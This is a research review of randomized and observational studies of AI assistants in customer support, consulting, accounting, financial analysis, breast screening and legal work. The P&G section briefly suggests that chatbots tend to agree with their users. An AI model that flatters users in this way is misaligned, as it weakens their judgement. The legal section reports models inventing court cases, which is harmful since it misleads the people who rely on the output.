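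The 15% rise in issues resolved per hour came almost entirely from workers handling more chats. Chats became 3.7 minutes (8.5%) shorter, which alone would let someone handle about 9% more an hour. Workers handled about 15% more, so they must also have been working on more chats at once. The share of chats that ended with the problem solved rose by 1.3 percentage points from 82%, which could be chance. Customers were no more or less willing to recommend the worker. The 14% average gain and 34% gain for novices that people still quote come from the 2023 working paper by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. The 15% figure is from the published article.

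Managers decided who got the tool first, so they could have favoured people who were about to improve anyway. Two checks reduce this concern. In a small pilot, the company chose about half of some 50 workers at random to get the tool, and the 22 who got it improved about as much as workers in the full rollout. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no record of who was in the pilot's comparison group, so they compared the 22 with other workers. They also re-estimated the effect using the date each worker's team started using the tool, which managers could not easily tailor to individuals. This raised the estimated gain from 0.30 to 0.55 extra issues an hour.

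### Large gains for novices and little for veterans

Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted workers into fifths by their earlier speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction. The bottom fifth resolved 36% more issues per hour with the tool. The top fifth resolved no more than before, and their resolution rates and satisfaction scores fell slightly. Workers in their first month resolved about 0.7 more issues an hour, while those with more than a year in the job showed no gain.

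New workers who had the tool from the start were resolving 2.5 issues an hour after two months, a rate that those without it took eight to ten months to reach. Faster training matters in an industry where, by one estimate that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, 60% of workers leave each year. Newer workers with the tool were also less likely to quit, although managers may have given it to people they expected to stay.

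The most likely explanation is that the assistant passed on the habits of the best workers, whose chats the supplier had singled out in training. After the rollout, weaker workers' messages became more like those of stronger workers. The best workers presumably already knew the advice they were getting, but they followed it about as often as everyone else. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that they sometimes accepted an adequate suggestion when they could have written a better reply. If so, the supplier will have fewer good examples for training later versions.

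On average, workers followed 38% of the suggestions. The fifth of workers who followed the most in their first month resolved close to 25% more issues per hour, compared with 10% more for the fifth who followed the fewest. Some of that gap may exist because people who found the suggestions useful chose to follow more of them.

### When the tool went down

The assistant sometimes failed for a few minutes to a few hours. On 10 September 2020, an engineer's load test crashed it, and almost no chats received suggestions for part of that morning. These outages let researchers test whether workers had learned something or had only been relying on the tool.

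When outages cut off the assistant's suggestions, workers who had used it for only a month were not much faster than before they got it. After three months of use, they finished chats noticeably faster during outages. The improvement was concentrated among workers who had followed the suggestions closely from the beginning, and those who had mostly ignored them showed none.

The outages provide good evidence that some workers learned from the tool, but poor evidence of how much they learned. The estimated time savings were larger during outages (15% to 25%) than when the tool was working (10% to 15%), which is hard to explain unless the outages coincided with different kinds of chat. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could also measure only how long these chats lasted, not whether the worker solved the problem.

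### After-sales chats at Alibaba

The chats in the Alibaba experiment were much shorter. Taobao, the company's main shopping platform, receives about 400,000 requests a day for help with orders, mostly about refunds, exchanges and shipping fees. Customers first deal with a chatbot and can then move to a person. Chats with workers last just under eight minutes on average, and each worker handles two or three at once.

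For four weeks in early 2024, Ni and colleagues compared 2,895 randomly chosen workers who had the assistant with 3,045 who did not. All had been in the job for less than a year. The assistant suggested a diagnosis and then a solution, and the worker could send either with one click. On an average day, workers with the assistant used a suggestion in 29% of their chats. About 18% of these workers never used one.

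The table gives the effect of access and the effect of use. "Use" means going from using suggestions in no chats to using one in every chat, which few people did.

| Outcome | Effect of access | Effect of use |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | 7.9% shorter | 27.6% shorter |
| Length of the whole chat | 1.1% shorter | 4.1% shorter |
| Customer rating (1 to 5) | up 0.04 | up 0.18 |
| Share of ratings that were 1 or 2 | down 1.2 points | down 5.4 points |
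| Customers back within three days with the same problem | no detectable change | no detectable change |

Access saved workers only about three of the roughly 36 seconds they took to identify a problem, and about five seconds on the chat as a whole. Even instant diagnosis would have shortened the average chat by less than 8%. At the software company, finding the fault took much of a 40-minute conversation, so there was far more time to save.

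Like the insurance clerk, workers with the tool saved time but did not handle more chats per day. Among the weakest fifth of workers, those with the tool handled slightly fewer than those without it.

Customers came back with the same problem after 38% of chats, and the data rule out a change of more than about half a percentage point from access to the tool. Ni and colleagues point out that the rules on what staff could offer stayed the same throughout, and a quicker, more polite explanation can't get a customer a refund that the rules don't allow.

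### Did the best workers get worse?

Ni and colleagues also sorted workers into fifths by their customer ratings in the four weeks before the experiment. Access raised ratings by 0.81 points in the bottom fifth and lowered them by 0.28 points in the top fifth. Customers of top-fifth workers with access were also slightly more likely to contact support again within three days.

Their explanation is that the tool led top performers to switch between chats more. Top performers who used suggestions spent an estimated 27% more time away from each customer, though the evidence for that figure is weak. They took 9% longer to reply overall, with the delays coming late in the chat, and more of their customers returned within ten minutes. They did not receive more chats than top performers without the tool, so a heavier workload does not explain the delays.

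Part of the gap between the fifths is probably luck, however. Each worker had only about 37 rated chats in the weeks used for sorting, and single ratings vary so much that chance would typically move a worker's average by 0.3 points. The bottom fifth must have included people who had met unusually angry customers and would have done better the next month anyway, and some of the top fifth had been lucky.

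Comparing each fifth with the same fifth of the comparison group would remove this problem, but the regression that Ni and colleagues report lists no separate time trend for each fifth. Its estimate for the bottom fifth (0.81) is nearly identical to the raw rise in that group's ratings (0.80), so it doesn't seem to adjust for luck. The extra switching could also be affected, because workers tend to get better ratings when they switch less. The results for the whole group don't depend on this sorting.

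Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for the same problem at the software company. Output rose among weak, middling and strong workers alike, a pattern that luck alone would not produce. But their check covered issues resolved per hour, not the quality scores, which slipped among top workers. It is therefore reasonable to believe that the best support workers gain little, but less certain that the tools make them worse.

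### When a fast reply backfires

Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas of Harvard Business School ran a third experiment, with 138 workers and more than 250,000 chats. The company switched on AI-suggested replies for different workers on different dates in 2021 and told them only the day before, according to the *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*. The dates were unrelated to workers' experience, speed or workload.

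Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* reports that workers with AI suggestions replied 22% faster and sent more messages, which also scored higher for empathy and information. It adds that a hypothetical worker with no experience would reply about 70% faster. When Zhang and Narayandas instead split workers at the median of 190 days in the job, they found a much smaller gap between newer and more experienced workers, with reply times falling by roughly 36% for the newer half and 28% for the others.

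Faster replies did not always please customers. When people wanted to cancel a subscription, the suggestions helped workers find out why and offer alternatives, and customers' messages became more positive. But when customers complained again about the same problem, such as repeated delivery failures, their mood barely improved.

When a human worker replied very quickly after a chatbot had failed to help, customers suspected that they were still talking to a machine, and a longer delay improved their mood. Workers were also slightly less likely to use the AI's suggestions in chats where the chatbot had failed to understand the customer, perhaps because they trusted the AI less or thought the customer would.

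*Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*, by Zhang and Narayandas, reports that AI improved the mood of staff at a meal delivery company who worked only on chats. But it worsened the mood of those who also worked in other channels, apparently because those channels now seemed worse than chatting with AI help.

### One tool, several verdicts

Different measures of success can give different results, even within one company. At the software company, the tone of customers' messages improved by half a standard deviation and requests to speak to a manager fell by almost a quarter, but satisfaction survey scores did not change.

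The size of the gain at Taobao depends on what is measured. Support staff identified problems 28% faster when they used the tool. Across all staff with licences, however, chats were about 1% shorter and each person handled no more of them. The tool also did not improve how well customers' problems were fixed, since just as many people came back.

Repeat contacts deserve more attention than they usually get, because each one is another chat to handle. If the share of Taobao chats leading to a second contact had fallen from 38% to 36%, staff would have had at least two fewer chats in every hundred. That would have saved more of their time than making every chat 1% shorter.

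Incentives may also help explain why the software company got more output from the time saved. Its workers typically received bonuses for meeting targets such as chats per hour, and managers estimated that bonuses made up 20% to 40% of take-home pay, so staff had good reason to take another customer when a chat ended early. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that the company could have handled the same number of issues with 12% fewer hours of work, but they had no data on whether it cut hours or hired fewer people.

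### Work without scripts or logs

AI helped with uncommon questions as well as repetitive ones. At the software company, two subjects (payroll and taxes, and account access) made up half of all chats, and the tool shortened these by about 10%. It shortened chats on moderately rare subjects by 14% and on the rarest by 11%. It also helped each worker most with the subjects they had seen least. Staff already knew how to do common tasks such as resetting a password, so the tool could add less there.

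This suggests that people in less routine jobs could gain most when a task is new to them. But the assistant could help with unusual questions partly because a colleague had usually handled a similar one, and the company had kept the conversation and its outcome. Someone deciding whether to enter a new market has no such records to draw on. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also warn that a tool trained on past chats could spread outdated advice if a product changes quickly.

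Mistakes in customer support also often come to light quickly. If a suggested fix doesn't work, the customer says so, usually while the worker is still in the chat. An error in a contract or a sales forecast may go unnoticed for months. An AI tool could therefore save as much time in those jobs but do more damage, because its errors would go uncorrected for longer.

The results on experience are also hard to apply to other jobs. After a year of technical support, a worker has probably seen most of the common questions, which may be why veterans gained nothing. A lawyer or an analyst with one year's experience is still a beginner, so gains in those professions could continue much later into a career. But AI may be less able to supply what those beginners lack.

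Brynjolfsson and colleagues could detect a 15% gain because they had millions of timed chats. Other jobs lack such logs, so an equally large gain among policy advisers might go unnoticed. The scarcity of measured gains among policy advisers is therefore weak evidence that AI doesn't help them.

All these tools were assistants, and the newest dates from early 2024. *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, from the Tuck School of Business, reports that Taobao has since tested an AI agent that talks to customers while a person supervises.

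## Business analysis and consulting: where gains turn into losses

A consultant who tells a client to invest in the wrong brand may not find out for a year, and by then it is hard to tell what went wrong.

In 2023, Boston Consulting Group (BCG) let researchers test AI on this kind of work. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, published in a journal in 2026, covers 758 of the firm's consultants, about 7% of those who did not manage others. Each consultant first did a task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work with no AI, with a chat tool running GPT-4, or with the same tool plus videos and documents on how to use it well. An honest effort counted towards the annual bonus, and BCG told supervisors who had finished in the top 20%, so participants had good reason to try.

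### Developing a shoe

About half of the consultants (385) had to develop a shoe for a neglected market. The work consisted of 18 tasks, such as proposing at least ten ideas, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. An executive at a large footwear company confirmed that the sequence closely matched the company's own process.

Consultants with GPT-4 completed 91% of the tasks, or 93% if they also had the training, compared with 82% for those without AI. They reached the last task after 61 to 65 minutes instead of 84. Business school students graded the answers from 1 to 10, and those written with GPT-4 averaged 5.7 to 5.9, compared with 4.4 without AI, an improvement of 30% to 34%.

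The size of the quality gain depends on who grades and what they grade. Design students who knew footwear graded all 18 answers and found an improvement of 36% to 39%. When design students judged only the shoe ideas, one at a time and for creativity alone, the improvement was 12% to 14%. The gains are large enough to support the same conclusion in both cases.

The researchers put these tasks inside the capability boundary because GPT-4 had given useful, high-quality answers to straightforward requests in earlier tests. By this definition, a task can lie outside the boundary even if the model could do it with a lot of guidance, so the boundary depends on users' effort as well as on the model.

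### The case that GPT-4 got wrong

The other 373 consultants worked on a business case:

1. The researchers and BCG started from the kind of case that the firm uses in job interviews and adapted it.
2. As a first task, without AI, each consultant analysed a company's sales channels and recommended the one with the most potential for growth.
3. Each then received financial data on the company's brands in a spreadsheet, along with notes of interviews with company insiders. They had to tell the chief executive which brand had the most potential and how to improve it.
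4. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interview notes changed what the figures meant. Given the instructions, the data and the notes, GPT-4 picked the wrong brand. The researchers had tested and revised the case several times to make sure that the model would struggle with it.
5. BCG consultants marked each recommendation right or wrong. Separately, graders who had not been told the right answer scored how coherent and persuasive it was.

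| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence score (1 to 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Right recommendations per hour | 1.35 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| Wrong recommendations per hour | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.92 |

The last two rows follow from the first two. The drop is 19 percentage points, although people often quote it as 19%, and the article's own summary also gives it that way. The two AI groups together were right about 65% of the time, 19 points below the consultants without AI. In relative terms, they were 23% less likely to be right and more than twice as likely to be wrong.

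The consultants with AI worked faster, so they produced as many correct recommendations per hour as those without it. But they also produced two to four times as many wrong ones per hour, and a client can't tell which are which. Adjusted for quality, productivity therefore fell.

Training did not improve accuracy. Consultants who received it were right less often than those who had only the tool, though the difference could be due to chance. The trained consultants also finished about five minutes sooner, possibly because they trusted the tool more.

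### Why the consultants missed it

GPT-4's answer matched the spreadsheet, which seemed to contain all the evidence needed. To find the mistake, a consultant had to read the interview notes closely and connect them to the figures, which was most of the work of solving the case. GPT-4 also wrote the persuasive part of the task well, so readers could not tell from the writing that the analysis was wrong.

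Colleagues reading the recommendations would have had the same trouble. Among consultants who chose the wrong brand, those with AI scored 1.4 to 1.8 points higher for coherence than those without. Wrong answers written with AI therefore scored about 7 out of 10, while right answers written without it averaged 6. The estimate is rough because only 105 people chose the wrong brand, but reviewers who judge a report by how well it is argued would probably have preferred the wrong answer.

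The consultants were well-paid specialists doing familiar work with a bonus at stake. They were free to reject the tool's answer, and they would have done better had they ignored the tool. This is good evidence that expertise alone doesn't protect people from a convincing mistake, but it comes from one case, one model and consultants early in their careers. The plans the researchers registered before the trial also did not mention the idea of a jagged frontier.

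### Product ideas at Procter & Gamble

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) found a milder version of the same split within a single task. In mid-2024, 791 employees of the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble spent a day developing ideas for real problems in their own business units, such as baby care or grooming. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, and with or without a chat tool running GPT-4. Each pair had one commercial and one R&D employee. Everyone proposed five ideas, chose one and developed it into a full proposal. Experts then scored the proposals without knowing who had used AI.

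Compared with individuals without AI, pairs without AI scored about 6% higher, individuals with AI nearly 10% higher, and pairs with AI about 10% higher. So one person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. Adding a colleague to someone with AI barely changed the average score, but it seemed to help produce exceptional proposals. About 15% of proposals by pairs with AI ranked in the top tenth, compared with 6% of those by individuals without it.

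Proposals written with AI were also more than twice as long as those written without it, and the experts might have scored them higher for their length. The researchers think this is unlikely, because longer proposals did not score higher among people without AI, and the AI users' five initial ideas were already better before they developed one.

AI did not help people choose among their five ideas. Pairs without AI picked their own best idea about half the time, while people with AI, alone or in pairs, did so about 37% of the time. Picking at random would succeed 20% of the time. The researchers suggest that the lower rate with AI may be because chatbots tend to agree with their users, or because people understand ideas less deeply when a tool helped produce them. They also note that people may not have used AI to choose at all. The ideas that people with AI chose were still better on average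 because all five had improved.

The tool helped people work outside their specialism. When working alone without it, commercial staff tended to propose market-oriented ideas and research staff tended to propose technical ones, but this difference largely disappeared with the tool.

Participants with AI were 9 percentage points less likely to expect a place in the top tenth, even though their proposals were better, so people don't always overrate work they do with AI. The experts' scores are weak evidence of which products would sell, and Ju and Aral's adverts show how weakly such scores can predict what customers do. Procter & Gamble gave money to the Harvard institute behind the research and had earlier paid one of the researchers, Karim Lakhani, as a consultant.

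### Would the AI have done better alone?

Both trials compare people who have AI with people who don't, but employers can also let AI do the job alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. Most involved older kinds of AI, such as software that classifies images, rather than chatbots.

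To compare such different experiments, the researchers divided each gap in performance by the typical spread of scores among participants. By convention, a result of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. People with AI beat people alone by 0.64, but they did worse, by 0.23, than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

In one set of experiments, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time on their own. The AI was right 73% of the time, and people who saw its answers were right 69% of the time. The AI helped them a lot, but they would have done better by always accepting its answer. When the same researchers tested people on pictures of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%.

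This pattern held more widely. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 on average, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgement.

The results also differed by kind of task. When people had to choose between set options, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.27. On creative tasks, such as producing a text or an image, the combination did better by 0.19, though this could be chance because there were only 34 results. The difference between the two kinds of task was too large to be chance. Creative work often includes routine parts that people can hand over, while in most of the decision experiments the person and the AI each made the whole decision and the person had the last word. Only three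 of the experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the job.

The BCG case is an exception to one of these patterns. The consultants were much better than GPT-4 at choosing the brand, so the combination should have done well, but it didn't. This is probably because they made only one decision and had nothing to compare the tool's answer with, whereas someone who looks at a hundred bird pictures can notice which ones the AI gets wrong.

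Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers. The pattern therefore also held for generative AI, in an almost entirely new set of experiments. The combination did better where people and AI divided the work, though this could reflect other features of those studies.

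In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people answered 55.5% of questions correctly by themselves and did much better with AI, even with a fairly weak model. They also improved on questions the AI could not answer alone, so they were doing more than copying its answers. People working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o by itself.

People using AI to spot fake reviews did worse than the AI alone but still better than without it, so an employer would gain less than it could. The failure at BCG was different because the consultants did worse with the tool than without it.

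### Accounting and financial analysis on the job

Evidence from real analytical work is thinner because firms rarely adopt AI at random. The best-known study in accounting, Choi and Xie's *Human + AI in Accounting* (2025), surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and mid-sized companies that used AI-based accounting software. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that accountants with AI finalised monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner than those without and spent 8.5% less time on routine processing, or about three and a half hours of a 40-hour week.

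Accountants with AI also supported 55% more clients a week, but the number of unique clients did not differ significantly (CFO Brew, 2025). Presumably they served the same clients more often, which may be better service but is much less than a 55% increase in business. Firms also chose whether to use AI, so the better-run ones may have adopted it first. For this reason, Choi and Xie planned a randomized experiment with about 300 accountants.

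Accounting software can attach a confidence score to each entry it suggests. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, senior accountants stepped in when that score dropped, while junior ones tended to accept the entry anyway. Such warnings apparently help only people who know how to respond to them. Checking the ledger against the bank statement catches a missing payment but not one filed under the wrong heading.

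Financial analysts' work is easier to score, because their earnings forecasts can be compared with the published figures a few months later. Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2025) studied the effects of an AI platform launched in 2023 by FactSet, which supplies data to analysts. Analysts who adopted it published sooner, and their reports used 40% more distinct sources and covered 34% more topics. But as at BCG, the reports that looked more thorough contained worse judgement, and forecast errors rose by 59%.

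Kimbrough, Subasi and Liu, in *AI-powered Analysts*, found the opposite. Analysts at brokerages that had integrated AI more fully made more accurate forecasts, apparently because AI offset their fatigue and habitual optimism. Neither study assigned AI at random. Xue and colleagues tracked one platform that changed how analysts wrote reports, while Kimbrough and colleagues compared brokerages by how fully they had integrated AI. Brokerages that integrated it more fully may also have better data and stronger analysts. Together, the studies suggest that AI can make forecasts better or worse depending on how analysts use it, but neither estimate is reliable enough to base plans on.

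The quality of models' own forecasts also varies. In *The Promise and Peril of Generative AI*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2024) had GPT forecast earnings after companies published their results. GPT focused on much the same parts of the text as human analysts, but this did not always make its forecasts more accurate, and its skill with numbers varied a lot between contexts. The researchers suggest that the hard part of the job may shift from processing information to evaluating what the model produces.

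Counts of output do not measure this shift. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard describes a study of about 76,000 articles on Seeking Alpha, a website where investors publish their analysis. Writers who adopted AI published 33.1% more articles than those who did not, but a longer list of articles does not help a reader decide which shares to buy.

### Breast screening, where misses come to light

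Reading mammograms is also a decision task, yet AI clearly helped there. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with AI support or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The software, which is built for scans and is not a chatbot, scored each scan for risk. One radiologist then read most scans, and two read the highest-risk ones.

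Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for those without it, and did not raise more false alarms. Interim results had also shown a 44% cut in reading workload, ecancer reported in January 2026. This is a productivity gain in the strict sense because workload fell without a loss of quality.

Missed cancers often show up later, so the researchers calculated these percentages by counting cancers diagnosed between screening rounds as well as those found at screening. Cancers between rounds were 12% less common in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers found at screening may therefore have been slow-growing ones that would not have caused symptoms before the next round.

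Much of the difference from the BCG study lies in how the work was organised. The risk score determined how many radiologists looked at a scan, so nobody had to decide for each scan how far to trust the software. The BCG consultants had to make that decision themselves, without knowing how well the tool had performed on such cases.

The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study that suggests another way to organise such work. Across more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases, groups that mixed people and AI models were more accurate than either alone, because people and models made different mistakes, which cancelled out. This should work best if people reach their own view first, since a consultant who starts from the model's answer is likely to repeat its mistake.

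### What turns a gain into a loss

The consultants did worse with AI because the model gave a wrong answer that looked right, checking that answer took about as much work as solving the case, and they trusted the tool on a question they usually got right without it.

Better models should make the first problem rarer, and a current model might well choose the right brand. Consultants who simply copied its answer would do better than they did without AI if it was right more than 84.5% of the time, which was their own accuracy. Above that threshold, the bigger risk is that people overrule the model when it is right, as the spotters of fake hotel reviews presumably did. That loses some of the gain but still leaves people better off than they were without AI.

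The effort needed to check answers will probably fall more slowly. When a model quotes the sentence it relied on, a reader can quickly spot a misreading, but the quote won't reveal a detail whose importance the model missed, and the BCG case depended on such details. To find omissions, a person still has to read the material or test the answer another way.

Misplaced trust may even grow with use. Someone who has seen a tool get 50 answers right has little reason to check the next one, so the rare mistake is more likely to get through. People can learn when to trust a tool if they find out whether its answers were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and found that most studies gave participants no such feedback. Those that did had somewhat better results, though the evidence is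 tentative. When the AI explained its answers, the human–AI combination did better if people also got feedback and worse if they did not.

Strategy consultants seldom get such feedback, because nobody learns how the brand they rejected would have performed. A firm could provide some by testing each new model on old cases with known answers and telling staff where it failed. Researchers have done something similar in legal work by repeating their trials with successive models.

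## Legal work tested with successive AI models

Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, and colleagues have run three randomized trials of AI in legal work since 2023, using newer models each time. Another group has since tested AI use by practising patent attorneys over three months. Few other professions offer as good a chance to see whether stronger models bring larger gains. Law is also a demanding test because a judge or an opponent may check every citation, and one badly chosen word can change a document's meaning.

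### Four tasks with GPT-4

In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) report a trial from the summer of 2023. They enrolled 60 Minnesota law students and replaced the 22 who dropped out from a waiting list, and 59 finished. Each was paid a flat $300, so working slowly did not earn anyone more.

The students watched about two hours of training videos on using GPT-4 for legal analysis, then did four tasks of the kind junior lawyers get. Half used GPT-4 for the complaint and the contract, and the other half used it for the handbook and the memo. The researchers told them to imagine a client who was worried about the bill, and to stop once they would be happy to hand the work to a supervisor. Grades are on the American four-point scale, where 3.0 is a B and 3.3 is a B+.

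| Task | Time limit | Minutes without and with GPT-4 | Grade without and with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint to start a federal lawsuit | 5 hours | 161 and 122 | 3.14 and 3.31 |
| Contract between a homeowner and a house painter | 2 hours | 70 and 48 | 3.00 and 3.24 |
| Handbook page on employees' right to breaks for pumping breast milk | 1 hour | 37 and 29 | 3.20 and 3.26 |
| Memo advising a client whether a product needs an allergy warning | 5 hours | 244 and 216 | 2.92 and 2.85 |

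The students took less time on every task, from 12% less on the memo to 32% less on the contract, so they could do between 13% and 47% more work an hour. The improvement in grades was clearly more than chance only on the contract.

GPT-4 helped least with the memo, for which students had to read four court cases and work out how the cases applied to the client. This task was the most like the brand case on which the Boston consultants did worse with GPT-4, so it was probably near the limit of what GPT-4 could do. But GPT-4 did not make the memos detectably worse, and the students still saved almost half an hour.

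Weaker students gained the most in quality, at least on tasks where quality improved. Without GPT-4, a student who scored one grade point higher than another on a different task tended to score 0.66 points higher on the complaint. With GPT-4, that gap shrank to 0.16 points. The gap narrowed similarly on the contract. Fast and slow workers saved roughly the same share of their time.

In a survey before they knew their grades, the students ranked the four tasks by how much GPT-4 had helped, and their average ranking matched the order of its measured effects on quality. Choi and colleagues take this as a sign that people can tell when to use AI. However, ranking the tasks by time saved gives the same order, so students may just have noticed where they finished early.

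The students timed themselves, and one professor from the research team graded all the answers to each task without knowing who had used AI. A larger trial with outside graders would have been more convincing, but the time savings were consistent enough that these weaknesses probably don't explain them.

Choi and colleagues thought their results were almost certainly a lower bound on what AI could do for lawyers. They expected specialised legal tools, more practice and better models to increase the gains.

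### Legal sources and a reasoning model

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), by Schwarcz and other colleagues, tested part of that prediction. Upper-level law students did six legal tasks with one of two AI tools or with no AI. One tool, Vincent AI, is made for lawyers and uses retrieval-augmented generation, meaning it looks up legal sources and has the model base its answer on them. The other was o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model that works through a problem in steps before answering.

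Both tools significantly improved the quality of the students' work, whereas GPT-4 had done so only for the contract. Productivity rose significantly on five of the six tasks, by 38% to 115% with Vincent and by 34% to 140% with o1-preview. These figures presumably reflect better quality as well as speed, so they aren't directly comparable with the 13% to 47% from 2023.

The effects were particularly strong on complex tasks, such as writing a persuasive letter or analysing a complaint, whereas in 2023 the most analytical task had gained least. If the tasks were otherwise comparable, this would be the clearest sign in these trials that the capability boundary had moved.

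Language models sometimes invent court cases or facts, and a lawyer who files an invented case can face embarrassment or worse. Students using o1-preview produced deeper analysis but included some invented material, while those using Vincent included about as much as students without AI. The researchers suggest combining the two tools' techniques, since o1-preview's improved depth and Vincent's seemed to keep the work tied to real sources.

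In *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work*, published by Insurance Thought Leadership, one of the researchers says the case for AI had previously been "unclear at best". In many settings, lawyers, especially highly skilled ones, had taken longer to check and correct AI-assisted work than to write it themselves, or had ended up with something worse. The researcher thinks the new evidence is starting to favour AI decisively. But the trial tested students, so it can't show whether the tools now help the skilled lawyers who had benefited least.

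### Taking the tool away from students

Schwarcz had come to think that the greatest risk of AI in law was that it would weaken lawyers' own judgment. In American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, a podcast interview, he describes a trial that he and his colleagues designed to detect this. In the autumn of 2025, second- and third-year Minnesota students worked through a single assignment in three hours:

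1. They summarised the legal rules in a fixed set of materials. A random half used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had instructions to check its summary against the sources and ask follow-up questions.
2. They answered multiple-choice questions about the materials, without AI.
3. They wrote a memo that applied the rules to an invented situation, again without AI.
4. They revised the memo, and this time everyone used AI.

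Students who had used AI for the summary went on to write better memos without it than students who had not used it. The researchers had preregistered the opposite prediction, expecting that students who used AI would not have absorbed the material.

Schwarcz thinks AI helped the students understand the rules. Students with AI had written better summaries, and their advantage in the memos disappeared when the researchers compared students whose summaries were equally good. His explanation is plausible, but this comparison is weaker evidence than the trial. A student who writes an equally good summary without AI is probably more able than one who used it, and that alone would shrink the AI users' lead in the memos.

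Revising with AI helped students who had written weak memos and hurt those who had written strong ones. Schwarcz suspects that the stronger writers, tired and with only about 20 minutes left, accepted small wording changes that made their text less precise. He calls this speculation. Everyone had AI at this stage, so there was no comparison group revising without it. Some of the pattern could also be chance, as with the customer ratings at Taobao.

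The instructions students receive may matter as much as the model they use. These students had to check the AI's summary against the materials, so they read the sources with the summary as a guide. Someone who pastes in a question and copies the answer could learn much less. Schwarcz says that a different design might have confirmed the original prediction, and he is still wary of letting first-year students rely on AI. A three-hour experiment also can't show how years of AI use affect lawyers.

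### Three months with patent attorneys

David Autor has argued that AI can open skilled work to newcomers. *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) tests whether those newcomers would become skilled themselves. Autor and six Google employees followed 133 patent attorneys at 11 American law firms for three months. Juniors in this field normally need years of supervised practice.

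A patent application describes an invention and sets out claims, the sentences that define what the patent protects. If the claims are too narrow, a competitor can copy the idea with a small change, and if they are too broad, a court may strike them down.

*Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (Park, 2026) describes the design of the experiment. Google invited 24 firms that regularly draft its patents, and those that joined put forward 156 lawyers, of whom 133 completed the introduction. The researchers split the lawyers at random within each firm, balancing the groups by experience. Ninety got an AI tool for three months and 43 did not. Participants received their contracted hourly rates for time spent on test tasks.

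The tool was InFlow, an unreleased writing assistant from Google Labs. Lawyers could ask it to rewrite a passage, insert text that fitted the context, comment on a draft from the viewpoint of an editor or an expert, or check for inconsistencies using rules they had set. Google updated it several times during the trial and switched its main chat model to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison group kept their usual legal software and could use InFlow after the trial.

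After about ten days, every lawyer had up to two hours to draft part of a patent from a fictional inventor's notes and drawings. After about 90 days, they drafted a harder one. Two lawyers from a separate patent firm graded each draft without knowing who had used AI. They scored it from 1 to 5 on legal strength, technical accuracy, completeness, clarity and "useful vagueness", which means wording the claims broadly enough to cover variations on the invention.

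Access to the tool raised the average mark by 0.34 standard deviations after ten days and 0.38 after 90 days. The smaller gain would move a typical draft up about ten places in a ranking of a hundred drafts written without AI. Both groups had the same time limit, so output per hour also rose, unless lawyers with the tool used more of the time. Junior lawyers, those with less than seven years' experience, improved more than senior lawyers.

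The difference between 0.34 and 0.38 is small, so three months of practice and several updates to the tool don't seem to have added much. But the second draft was harder, which could have hidden an improvement.

Google's involvement is a reason for some caution. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ tackles Gen Z’s AI paradox*, Google ran the study, paid its direct costs and supplied the tool, though it describes the paper as independent research that Autor did as a visiting fellow. The firms also depend on Google for work, so their lawyers may have wanted its tool to look good. Blind grading by outsiders limits how much this could affect the marks.

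The trial also had no group of drafts written by AI alone. Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents* reports that current and former lawyers at Google and Meta told a conference in October 2026 that experienced attorneys often prefer AI-drafted patents in blind tests. Companies that buy thousands of patents have an interest in cheaper drafting, but if the lawyers are right, part of the gain in the trial may come from the quality of the tool's own text.

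### What the attorneys could do without it

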